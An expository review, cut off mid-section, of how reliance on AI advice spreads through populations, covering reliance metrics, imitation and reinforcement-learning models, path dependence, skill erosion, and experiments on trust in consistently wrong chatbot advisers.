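# How Reliance on AI Advice Spreads Through a Population: Over-reliance and Path Dependence

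## What reliance on AI advice is, and how models let it spread

AI advice is a recommendation, such as a forecast, a diagnosis or a draft answer, that an AI system gives to a person who still makes the decision. Reliance means acting on that advice. For example, an analyst who estimates demand for her firm's products might have an AI assistant. For each estimate, she can work alone, accept the assistant's figure, or check the figure against other sources before using it. Her colleagues have the same assistant and the same options. She learns from how her own estimates turn out, from what her colleagues do and, when she can see it, from how well it goes for them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates a population of people in roughly this position. Two important questions about such a population are whether it reaches near-total reliance, with almost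 everyone accepting AI advice almost always, and whether early experiences decide where it ends up.

### Measuring reliance

The obvious measure is the share of recommendations that a person goes along with. It is a poor one, because the person and the AI may have agreed anyway. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count only the disagreements. They define reliance as

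$$\Pr(a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H})$$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is the answer the person would have given alone. Suppose the analyst and the assistant agree on 80 estimates out of 100, and she takes its side on 15 of the other 20. Her final answers match the assistant's 95 times in 100, but her reliance is 0.75. To compute this a researcher needs to know $y^{H}$, which is why experimenters usually ask for a first answer before they show the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this order in 20 of them.

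Guo and colleagues define the appropriate level of reliance as that of an ideal person who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each source is right in cases like this, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Real people over-rely if they rely on the AI more than this ideal person would, and under-rely if they rely on it less. This framework has only two options, the AI's answer or one's own. When people can also check the advice, over-reliance means accepting advice when checking it or deciding alone would have served them better, and under-reliance means refusing advice that would have served them better than deciding alone.

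The analyst may accept the appropriate number of recommendations, 15 out of 20, and still pick the wrong 15. To separate errors in how much advice people accept from errors in which advice they accept, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who must accept the same share of advice as the real person but accepts the best of it. "Reliance loss" is how much worse this decision-maker does than an ideal one who can accept any share. "Discrimination loss" is how much worse the real person does than the constrained decision-maker, because they accept the wrong items. Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants accepted more than the appropriate share, as the original analysis had suggested, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came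 from accepting advice on the wrong questions. A model that tracks only how many people accept AI advice leaves out this kind of loss.

### Trust and adoption are different things

Trust is a person's expectation of how good the advice is, and either trust or reliance can occur without the other. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. The analyst may think the assistant is mediocre but still use its figure at six in the evening because checking it would take an hour. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings are a bad guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately.

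Adoption, meaning whether someone uses the tool at all, is even further from reliance. An analyst who opens the assistant every morning and tests everything it produces has fully adopted it, but usage statistics alone would not distinguish her from a colleague who pastes its answers straight into a report. The formula above would not distinguish them either if both submit the AI's answer. Biswas separates checked from unchecked acceptance because the simulation is largely about whether checking dies out.

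### Judging by outcome and judging by expectation

Many researchers use a simpler definition, in which over-reliance is accepting advice that turns out to be wrong. Raees and Papangelis found it in 10 of their 22 experiments. This definition also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, even though the advice didn't change their decision.

More seriously, the count of accepted errors can fall while decisions get worse. Suppose the analyst and the assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on 80. If she always accepts its answer, she gets 80 right and has 20 cases of "over-reliance". If she tosses a coin each time to decide whether to accept, she gets about 50 right but has only 10 such cases. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published work. People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone,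 which suggests that they accept too little advice. Yet researchers who count accepted errors in the same data conclude that they accept too much.

Biswas gives a compact example. An AI's answers are right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, with scores of 1, ½ and 0. Measure over-reliance as the score lost through unchecked acceptance. Someone who always accepts then has an expected over-reliance of

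$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.15.$$

Accepting may nonetheless be the best policy. It earns 0.85 on average, and even a flawless check could recover no more than the missing 0.15. If checking takes time and effort worth more than that, and the analyst would earn less than 0.85 working alone, she should accept every time. Her regret, the expected payoff she gives up relative to the best option, is then zero. The 0.15 is still a real loss and worth recording as exposure to error, but no change in her habits would remove it and leave her better off.

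Near-total reliance is therefore over-reliance only if the advice does not merit it. Guo and colleagues found that such reliance would have been largely justified in an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI outperformed the participants so consistently that the best possible mixture of human and AI answers was only marginally better than the AI's answers alone.

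Judging by expectation is also difficult, because somebody has to know the odds. Guo and colleagues had to estimate their ideal decision-maker from the experimental data, and they used upper and lower bounds because the estimate can overfit. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that for personal and moral advice, there may be no single correct answer to score against.

### Copying other people

All of the above concerns one person at one moment. Raees and Papangelis remark that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops over time, and models of spread need a rule for exactly that. One family of rules is imitation: people look at others and copy those who appear to do better. The standard equation for it is the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours with different payoffs gain and lose ground in a population:

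$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population with behaviour $i$, $dx_i/dt$ is the rate at which that share changes over time $t$, $\pi_i$ is the average payoff of the people who behave that way, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average payoff of everybody. With only two behaviours, accepting AI advice (share $x$, payoff $\pi_A$) and refusing it (share $1-x$, payoff $\pi_R$), it becomes

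$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(\pi_A - \pi_R).$$

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, derives this equation from a model of copying. A randomly chosen person compares their latest payoff with that of another randomly chosen person. If the other person did better, the first copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In a very large population, the share $x$ then follows the equation, apart from a rescaling of time. The factor $x(1-x)$ appears because two people with the same habit have nothing to copy from each other, so change is slow when a habit is rare, fastest when half the population has it, and slow again when nearly everyone does. If accepting has a payoff of 0.85 and refusing has a payoff of 0.70, acceptance takes about 29 units of time to rise from 10% to 90%.

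Real workplaces are finite, and people misjudge one another's success. The Fermi rule allows for both. A randomly chosen person, the focal individual, compares herself with another randomly chosen person, the role model, and copies with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda(\pi_f - \pi_r)}}$$

where $\pi_f$ is the focal individual's payoff, $\pi_r$ is the role model's, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $\lambda$ is the intensity of selection, or how strongly payoffs influence copying. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) spells out the range. At $\lambda = 0$ payoffs have no influence, and $p$ is one half whoever did better. For small $\lambda$ the probability is roughly linear in the payoff difference. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, people always copy someone who did better and never someone who did worse.

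Chance matters a good deal in small groups. Suppose one person in an office of 20 accepts AI advice, the rest refuse it, and accepting has the same advantage of 0.15. Under the Fermi rule with $\lambda = 1$, accepting has about a 15% chance of spreading to the whole office. Otherwise it dies out, even though it is the better habit. The chance of spreading rises to about 78% with $\lambda = 10$, or to about 56% if $\lambda$ stays at 1 but five people accept at the start.

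The sources disagree on how the two rules relate. According to *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, setting $\lambda = 1$ returns the replicator dynamic. Fontanari shows that copying rules that are nonlinear in the payoff difference, such as the Fermi rule, do not give the replicator equation even in an infinite population. Fontanari seems right, but the difference hardly matters in many models. If people compare average payoffs, the Fermi rule moves the population in the same direction as the replicator equation, but at a different speed.

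The choice of imitation rule matters when people compare their latest results. Suppose accepting AI advice gains one unit in eight cases out of ten and loses five units in the other two, while deciding alone always yields zero. Accepting then loses 0.2 units on average. Under Fontanari's linear rule, acceptance declines because the rare large losses count in full. Under the Fermi rule with a very high $\lambda$, acceptance spreads because an accepter's latest result is usually better than a refuser's. An AI that is usually helpful but occasionally disastrous could plausibly produce this pattern.

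*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices. This figure covers strategic choices in general, so it is a loose guide at best for AI advice. The review also cites evidence that people often respond to what others do rather than to what others earn. That is plausible for an office, where an analyst can see a colleague paste in an AI answer but may never learn whether it was any good. The analyst may still copy the colleague because of social proof, the pull towards a behaviour that comes from seeing others do it, which doesn't depend on payoffs.

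### Learning from one's own results

In the other family of models each person repeats what has paid off for her. The usual formal version is Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a person keeps a running score for each action in each situation. After every decision she revises the score of the action she took:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\Pi_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right)$$

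$Q(s_t,a_t)$ is her current score for taking action $a_t$ (say, accepting) in situation $s_t$ (say, a hard estimate) at time $t$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest experience gets relative to older ones. $\Pi_{t+1}$ is the payoff she has just received. The last term is the highest score among the actions $a'$ open to her in her next situation, $s_{t+1}$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight she gives it. In the version Zheng and colleagues describe, she usually picks the action with the highest score, but picks a random one with a small probability $\epsilon$.

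That small probability lets the analyst recover from bad luck. Suppose she ignores the future ($\gamma = 0$) and learns at rate $\alpha = 0.2$. Her score for accepting is 0.85, which is accurate, and working alone always gives her a reward of 0.70. Now the assistant gives her one wrong answer, worth zero. Her score for accepting drops to $0.8 \times 0.85 = 0.68$, just below 0.70, so she stops using the advice and collects no evidence that would correct the score. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and two actions to choose from, she will try the assistant again at random about once in 40 tasks, and a single right answer then raises the score to 0.744, so she starts using the advice again. With $\epsilon = 0$ she never does, and one wrong answer leaves her permanently under-relying on an assistant that is better than she is.

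### Stable states, path dependence and hysteresis

A stable state is a distribution of behaviours to which the population returns after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the population ends up there. In the two-behaviour replicator equation, the population does not change when $x$ is 0 or 1, because nobody shows the missing behaviour for others to copy. It can also rest at a point in between, where the two payoffs are equal. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) finds the same pattern, two uniform states and possibly one mixed state, in models of people who can contribute to a shared pot or free-ride. A resting point is not necessarily stable. If accepting always pays more, universal refusal is a resting point, but in a large population a handful of accepters is enough to start a rise to universal acceptance,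 which is the only stable state.

Suppose the payoff advantage of accepting depends on how many others accept, perhaps because managers set deadlines that only AI users can meet. Let the advantage be $0.3(x - 0.4)$, where $x$ is the share of people who accept. Accepters do better only when this share is above 40%, so acceptance rises to 100% from any starting point above 40% and falls to zero from any point below it. Both end states are stable and the 40% point is unstable. An office that starts at 39% therefore ends with no one accepting, while one that starts at 41% ends with everyone accepting. This is path dependence, meaning that the long-run outcome depends on the starting point or on early events even though the conditions are the same.

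The economic historian Paul David makes the same distinction in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000). He calls a process path-independent if it is bound to converge on one globally stable equilibrium, and path-dependent if it has two or more separate regions that it cannot leave once inside. He also insists that path dependence does not imply inefficiency. The bad case is lock-in, which here means a state that no individual gains by leaving, although everyone would be better off in another.

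Slow convergence can look like path dependence. With the constant advantage of 0.15, universal acceptance is the only stable state. If one large firm starts at 1% acceptance and another at 50%, they reach about 17% and 95% after 20 units of time, and an observer could easily conclude that their early differences had put them on separate paths. After 60 units both are at about 99% or above. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, calls a process outcome-dependent if the past affects what happens in a given period, and equilibrium-dependent if the past affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. Only equilibrium dependence supports the claim that early experiences decide where a population ends up, and a single survey of two firms cannot establish it. The analyst who gave up on her assistant shows both cases. She loses some 40 tasks to bad luck if she experiments a little at random, and the loss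 is permanent if she never does.

Her case also illustrates Page's point that increasing returns, where an action becomes more beneficial as more people take it, are neither necessary nor sufficient for the past to matter. Other people's behaviour played no part in her case. Page also distinguishes early random events, which shift the odds, from sensitivity to the starting point in a process without randomness. Writers on AI reliance tend to draw this distinction less strictly. For example, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses "path dependence" for a model with no randomness in its main form.

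That model is a good illustration of how a second stable state can appear. It follows a single learner with a skill level $\theta$ and a share $p$ of tasks that she delegates to an AI. Practice raises her skill and delegation lets it decay. If $p$ is fixed, skill settles at one level wherever it began; with the model's default decay rate and 30% of tasks delegated, that level is about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and Vishnoi then let $p$ respond to results:

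$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\left((1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\right)$$

where $\theta_a$ is the AI's skill, the squared terms are the expected losses of the learner and of the AI, and $\kappa$ is the speed of adjustment. This has the form of the two-behaviour replicator equation, applied to one person's habits. There are now two stable states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and a boundary curve divides their basins. A learner who starts with more delegation than the curve allows for her skill slides to the bottom. A better AI moves the curve so that more starting points lead there. Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as qualitative and have not fitted it to human data, so the numbers mean little. What carries over is that neither practice nor adaptation produces two outcomes alone, and the coupling of the two does.

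Hysteresis is path dependence that appears when conditions change and then change back. The office example shows it if the 40% threshold becomes a threshold $k$ that falls as the assistant improves, so that the advantage of accepting is $0.3(x - k)$. At first, nearly everyone refuses and $k$ is 0.4. As the assistant improves, acceptance barely changes until $k$ reaches zero, and then it spreads to nearly everyone. If the assistant then deteriorates until $k$ is back at 0.4, acceptance stays near 100% because it is far above the threshold, and refusal returns only if $k$ rises past 1. At the same error rate, then, nearly everyone refuses the advice while the assistant is improving, but nearly everyone accepts it while the assistant is deteriorating. A modeller can test a simulation for hysteresis by running it from a low-trust start and a high-trust start under identical conditions and checking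 whether both runs settle in the same place, as Biswas does at each strength of social proof.

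## A small model of accepting and refusing AI advice

In the simplest model of reliance, people either accept the AI's answer on each task or refuse it and work alone, and nobody checks the answers. The analyst and her colleagues behave this way if deadlines leave no time to test the assistant's figures. The model leaves out anyone who uses advice without following it, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there must be traffic ahead and takes a third route. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) also leaves out this driver, because it models a person who follows an adviser's message with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway.

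With the same AI and the same people, imitation and learning from one's own results can lead to opposite outcomes.

### Imitation when accepting has a constant advantage

Suppose, as an illustration, that the AI is right 80% of the time, people working alone are right 70% of the time, and the payoff is the share of right answers. Under the replicator equation the share $x$ who accept then follows

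$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.1\,x(1-x).$$

The ratio of accepters to refusers, $x/(1-x)$, grows by a factor of $e^{0.1t}$. As acceptance rises from 10% to 90%, this ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes $\ln 81/0.1 \approx 44$ units of time. If only one person in a thousand accepts at the start, acceptance reaches 99% after about 115 units. As with the earlier advantage of 0.15, the starting point affects only how long the spread takes, so there is no path dependence. There is also no over-reliance, because the advice merits near-total reliance.

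Near-total reliance can also spread when the AI is the less accurate of the two. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) analyses a person who earns $\gamma$ for a right answer, loses $\beta$ for a wrong one, and pays an effort cost $\lambda$ for solving the task alone. It pays to accept if

$$P_{AI} \geq P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the probabilities that the AI and the person are right. With $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.15$, a person who is right 70% of the time should accept any AI that is right at least 55% of the time. If colleagues copy one another on these payoffs, an AI that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.05, and acceptance spreads to everyone at half the speed of the first example. *When Thinking Pays Off* calls this overreliance. The label fits if accuracy is all that counts, as it may for an employer who bears the errors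 and not the effort. The people themselves are better off accepting.

### Imitation when the advantage grows with use

If the advantage of accepting is now $-0.1 + 0.3x$, again as an illustration, the population tips as the office did, but at a threshold of one third. Below the threshold everyone ends up refusing, and above it nearly everyone ends up accepting. Starting from 40%, acceptance takes about 33 units of time to reach 90%. Starting from 34%, it takes about 66, because the two payoffs are almost equal near the threshold. During that time, a small office could easily drift across the threshold by chance.

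The advantage might grow for at least two reasons, which have very different implications for welfare. One is coordination. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) uses replicator dynamics to model doctors in a health system that introduces an AI tool. The tool shortens waits and reduces duplicate investigations, but only once enough doctors have reorganized their work around it. A simple version would give refusers a constant payoff of 0.7 and accepters $0.6 + 0.3x$, where $x$ is the share who accept. Everyone then earns 0.7 if all refuse and 0.9 if all accept, so the population is worse off if it gets locked into refusing.

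The other reason is that people lose the skill to work alone. Suppose accepting always has a payoff of 0.9, while refusing has a payoff of $1 - 0.3x$ because skill fades as AI use spreads. The advantage of accepting is again $-0.1 + 0.3x$, with the same threshold. But now everyone gets 1 if all refuse and 0.9 if all accept. Once all accept, a person who goes back to working alone gets only 0.7, so the population can stay stuck accepting even though everyone would do better if all refused. Because the advantage of accepting is the same in both versions of the model, a researcher who saw only the adoption curves of one population from each could not tell which had ended up in the worse state.

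### Published models with two behaviours

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, March 2026) still listed the evolution of delegation to AI among its recommended directions for research. Two models from later that year come close to the accept-or-refuse population, with skill as the mechanism in both. In each, people do a task with or without AI and copy others who appear to do better. Their only choice about AI is whether to use it for the task at all, so the models do not separate adoption from reliance.

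Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, give unaided work a payoff of $b_h s$, where $s$ is the person's skill. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards a floor $\eta$ with AI use. AI-assisted work pays $b_a - cx$, where the term $cx$ represents crowding: AI outputs resemble one another, so each is worth less as more people produce them. Once skill has caught up with adoption, the advantage of AI is

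$$b_a - b_h + \Gamma x, \qquad \Gamma = b_h(1-\eta) - c.$$

This is the straight line in the illustration, which is exactly $-0.1 + 0.3x$ when $b_h = 1$, $b_a = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.7$ and there is no crowding. If crowding outweighs skill loss, $\Gamma$ is negative, each new user makes AI less attractive to the next, and zero adoption and full adoption cannot both be stable. For a range of benefits, the population then settles at partial adoption. Tools with more varied output reduce crowding, and Frigerio and colleagues find that this can make widespread adoption harder to reverse.

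If people also switch at random at a rate $m$, for example out of curiosity, two stable states can exist only if $\Gamma > 8m$. With $\Gamma = 0.3$, $m must be below 0.0375, even at the most favourable value of $b_a$. In the example with a starting disadvantage of 0.1, the low-acceptance state disappears once $m$ reaches about 0.011, or roughly one random switch per person every 90 units of time. The population then goes to about 94% acceptance from any starting point, so random switching has removed the path dependence. This is desirable if the path dependence came from coordination, but harmful if it came from skill loss.

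The formula above assumes that everyone who works alone has the population's average skill. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) drops this assumption. Its model has the same structure, with unaided work worth $s$ (between 0 and 1) and AI-assisted work worth $b$, but its replicator equation compares $b$ with the average skill of the people who currently work alone. Without crowding or random switching, a population of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work ($b > 1$). Skill loss does not affect this threshold.

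It has a large effect on the way back. Imagine that everyone uses AI, nobody has any unaided skill left, and one person returns to working alone. She starts at zero and improves for as long as she holds out. Meanwhile she may copy an AI user and give up, or AI users may copy her, in which case they start from zero as well. Independent work spreads if each holdout converts more than one other person before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time she holds out, exceeds $b$. If payoffs influence copying only weakly, the condition is

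$$b < \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how fast skills adapt relative to how often people switch. In the main example $\rho = 0.4$ and the threshold is 0.29, or 0.32 with the stronger influence of payoffs that Lambiotte mostly uses. For any $b$ between 0.32 and 1, universal refusal and universal AI use are both stable.

The return threshold depends on how fast people relearn a skill and is unaffected by how fast they lose it. But faster loss makes it easier to tip into AI use initially. With $b = 0.6$ and skills already adjusted to people's habits, the tipping point falls from 71% adoption to 48% when skills erode four times as fast.

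Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70% AI users and an average skill of 0.6. Some returned to independent work and others ended with everyone using AI, depending on who had the skill. Skill counted about three times as much if a non-user had it, because only non-users display their skill for others to copy. The "one third" threshold in the illustration, like any such threshold, is therefore a poor forecasting tool by itself. If half of a group of experts started using AI yesterday, the group is above the threshold, but nobody has lost any skill yet and the group may well return to independent work.

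A temporary advantage can have a permanent effect. Lambiotte raised $b$ from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. With a 2% chance of random choice at each revision, none of 20 simulated populations stayed at high adoption after a boost of 15 time units, 30% did after 16, and all did after 17. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, 17 units is about four months. The same 2% of random choice reduces a population's dependence on its history but does not eliminate it, because it narrows the range of $b$ with two stable states from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

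Neither model is a forecast. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, and it assumes that people are identical, are equally likely to meet, and copy a skilled colleague without considering whether they have the skill to do as well. That last assumption is strong in a profession where people know roughly how good they are. In Lambiotte's tests, two stable states still exist under other copying rules, but the exact thresholds change.

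### Learning alone and lasting refusal

People who learn only from their own results can end up refusing an AI that everyone would adopt if people imitated one another. In the first illustration, the AI is right 80% of the time. A person is right 70% of the time and knows it, but she does not know how accurate the AI is. Her belief about its accuracy can be represented by a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, which gives an expected accuracy of $a/(a+b)$. Each right answer from the AI adds one to $a$, and each wrong answer adds one to $b$. She starts at Beta(3,1), an expected accuracy of 75%, and uses the AI until her expectation falls below 70%.

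| First answers | Belief | Expected accuracy | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Beta(3,2) | 60% | Quits | 0.20 |
| Right, wrong | Beta(4,2) | 67% | Quits | 0.16 |
| Right, right | Beta(5,1) | 83% | Continues | 0.64 |

So 36% of such people quit within two trials. Like the analyst who gave up on her assistant, they never learn that the AI is better than they are.

Others quit later. Her rule is equivalent to keeping a score that starts at 2, rises by 3 for each right answer and falls by 7 for each wrong one, and quitting when the score drops below zero. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the score rises by an average of one point per task, so people who get through the early tasks are fairly unlikely to quit. Over an unlimited number of tasks, about 55% quit, nearly all of them early on.

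Economists and organisation theorists call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) argues that any process that repeats success is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The analyst corrects an overestimate of the assistant because she keeps using it, but an underestimate remains because she stops. The paper offers this as an alternative to explanations of resistance to new things based on personality or culture. The same reasoning applies directly to AI advice. A survey that found half of a profession refusing a good tool would not show that they dislike machines, since early bad results could also have led them to stop using it.

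Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the effect to people who use an option less, without quitting it, when they think it inferior. Their low estimates are still corrected less than their high ones, and most learners end up underestimating the option even if they update by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief.

Each person's outcome is path dependent, since two early answers can decide whether that person ends up accepting or refusing advice. In a large population of isolated learners, individual luck averages out, so about 45% accept and 55% refuse every time. The population's outcome depends on early events only if people share them. For example, if all the analysts at a firm first ask the same assistant the same question, there is a 20% chance that all of them stop taking its advice on the first day.

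### Unnoticed errors and lasting acceptance

The hot stove argument implies that overestimates correct themselves, which is true only if people notice the errors. Suppose the AI is right just 60% of the time, against the person's own 70%, and she notices a share $q$ of its errors. She counts the rest as right answers. The accuracy she observes is

$$1 - 0.4q$$

which is above 70% whenever $q$ is below 0.75. If she notices half of the errors, the AI appears to be right 80% of the time. More experience doesn't help, because every additional task confirms the wrong figure. She loses ten right answers in every hundred tasks for as long as she goes on accepting, and this is over-reliance by any definition.

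The calculation assumes that she knows her own accuracy. If she also misses half of her own errors, she thinks she is right 85% of the time, so the AI's apparent 80% looks worse than her own work. The trap requires AI errors to be harder to notice than her own, by a margin that depends on the two accuracies. In this example, it occurs only if she notices AI errors less than three quarters as often as her own. That seems plausible for fluent text on an unfamiliar subject, but it is less plausible for the analyst's demand estimates, because sales figures eventually reveal a bad estimate, whoever made it.

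*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* studies a person who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She learns whether the machine was right only if she decides to act, so a doctor who orders no biopsy does not find out what it would have shown. She picks what looks best for each patient and never acts just to test the machine. Under some conditions, she remains unsure forever whether the machine is better than she is, and she regularly overrules it without ever dismissing it. She may also wrongly come to believe that the machine is better. Both failures can happen even if she updates her beliefs whenever she sees an outcome.

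Unnoticed errors do more damage when people imitate each other than when they learn alone. If colleagues compare apparent results, an AI that is right 60% of the time but seems right 80% of the time has an apparent advantage of 0.1. Acceptance then spreads exactly as in the first illustration, from 10% to 90% in 44 units of time, but each person who joins actually loses 0.1 per task. Isolated learners do better by accident. With half of the errors unnoticed, their points account behaves as it would for an AI that is right 80% of the time, so about 55% quit after early bad luck, and the same mechanism that made them under-rely on the good AI protects them from this one.

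### What removes the traps, and at what cost

The standard remedy for lasting refusal is to keep trying the AI occasionally. Suppose the person who quit after one wrong answer still uses the AI on one task in 20, picked at random. Her balance is at −5 points and gains one point per trial on average, so she needs five to seven trials, or 100 to 140 tasks, to return to regular use. She may quit again, but with unlimited trials her estimate converges on 80% and her refusal does not last. If the AI is worse than she is, she loses about one right answer in every 200 tasks for as long as she continues the trials.

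She could also commit to a trial period of 20 tasks before judging. After it, about 9% of people rate the good AI below 70%, whereas under the original rule just over half have quit by then. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, a person loses two right answers on average during the trial, compared with about 0.6 under the original rule, which makes people quit after about six uses. The trial looks worthwhile for anyone with a few hundred similar tasks ahead, but much less so if a single wrong answer can be disastrous.

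Slower learning has a similar effect. Someone who starts at Beta(12,4) also expects 75% accuracy but gives each new answer less weight, and only 4% of such people quit within two trials. As Denrell and March predict, learning that is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered protects good options from early rejection but also makes people stay longer with bad ones. In this example, the slower learners take about 12 uses to abandon the AI that is right 60% of the time, twice as many as before.

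Outside information can have the same effect without the wait. If the person sees an accurate record of 20 earlier answers, 16 of them right, her account starts with 22 points instead of 2. She would then quit right at the start only if the first four answers were all wrong, and the chance that she ever quits falls below 10%. Imitation also relies on outside information, because people who gave up can see that colleagues who kept going are right more often, and copy them. But somebody has to collect the record, and it has to cover similar tasks. If it comes only from colleagues who still use the AI, it may be too favourable, because it leaves out those who had bad experiences and quit.

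None of these remedies helps against unnoticed errors, and some make things worse. Occasional trials bring back people who had quit the bad AI after early bad luck, because it appears to be 80% accurate and each trial adds to that false record. A shared record from colleagues who miss the same errors brings them back faster. Making the errors visible does help, for instance by thoroughly checking a random tenth of the accepted answers and judging the AI on those alone. The person then sees the AI's true accuracy of 60% and quits after about six checks on average, or 60 tasks. If the effort of each check is worth a fifth of a right answer, checking takes the equivalent of 0.02 right answers per task, while staying with the bad AI loses her 0.1. The sample has to be random, since checking only the answers that look odd would make the AI seem worse than it is. She also needs more than one or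 two checks, because a good AI fails its first check one time in five and she may give it up after early bad luck.

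## Experiments on repeated advice from the same AI

The small model makes two strong assumptions about how a person learns: she lowers her estimate of the AI's accuracy whenever she sees that it was wrong, and she refuses its advice once that estimate falls below her own accuracy. Experiments that test this by giving people advice from the same AI several times have found that people stop relying on a bad AI if somebody tells them each time it was wrong. Without this feedback, people may keep accepting its advice even when they catch some of its errors, which the small model does not allow for.

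### An assistant that is always right, half right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed quiz questions with a chatbot. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants were right only about half the time. They then each discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, with instructions to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true.

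Depending on the group, the assistant was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth, it always disagreed, so reliance, as defined earlier, is the share of participants who switched to its answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates saw the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 did not. Experiment 3, with 420 undergraduates, assigned this feedback at random. Its fifth conversation was about the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant's final advice was always wrong. In the other experiments, the final advice was right for about half of the participants. Experiment 4, with 386 adults recruited online, gave everyone feedback and used GPT-5 alongside human advisers.

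The table gives reliance on the AI in the fifth conversation, by its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence in own answer | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, people relied on an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four about as much as on one that had been right every time (38% and 48%, a gap that could easily be chance). With feedback, a bad record reduced reliance, especially when people were confident in their own answer. When they were unsure, 61% still took the advice of an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. Yet when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the same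 group gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

Some of the reliance in the table is reasonable. Participants were badly overconfident, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. It was therefore sensible for someone in Experiment 3 to give up a confident answer because an assistant with a perfect record disagreed, even though the answer they switched to was wrong. The 61% is much harder to defend. Those participants knew that the assistant had been wrong every time, which is a reason to keep your own answer when a question has only two possible answers.

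Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and then lose it. In Experiment 1, reliance on the half-right assistant fell from 77% to 54% between the first and fourth conversations, and reliance on the always-wrong assistant fell from 56% to 35%. It rose again to 61% in the fifth conversation, probably because participants felt unsure about that question. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, reliance did not change systematically in any group.

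Whether people ever gain trust is less clear. Reliance on the assistant that was always right rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations of Experiment 1. The planned test in Experiment 4 found no significant rise, but it compared a first conversation in which the advice was mostly true with a last one in which it was true only half the time. In an unplanned comparison that avoided this mismatch, Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the AI with the perfect record had risen from 74% to 90%, though the result was weaker with a different baseline. A good record probably increases reliance somewhat if people get feedback, but reliance starts so high that it cannot rise much.

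The AI may have caused a small part of the decline by sometimes conceding that the participant was right. When it was defending a false answer, it conceded in about 2% of first conversations but 13% of fifth ones. This cannot explain much of the decline, because the same model also conceded in Experiment 2, where reliance held steady.

### Noticing errors without learning from them

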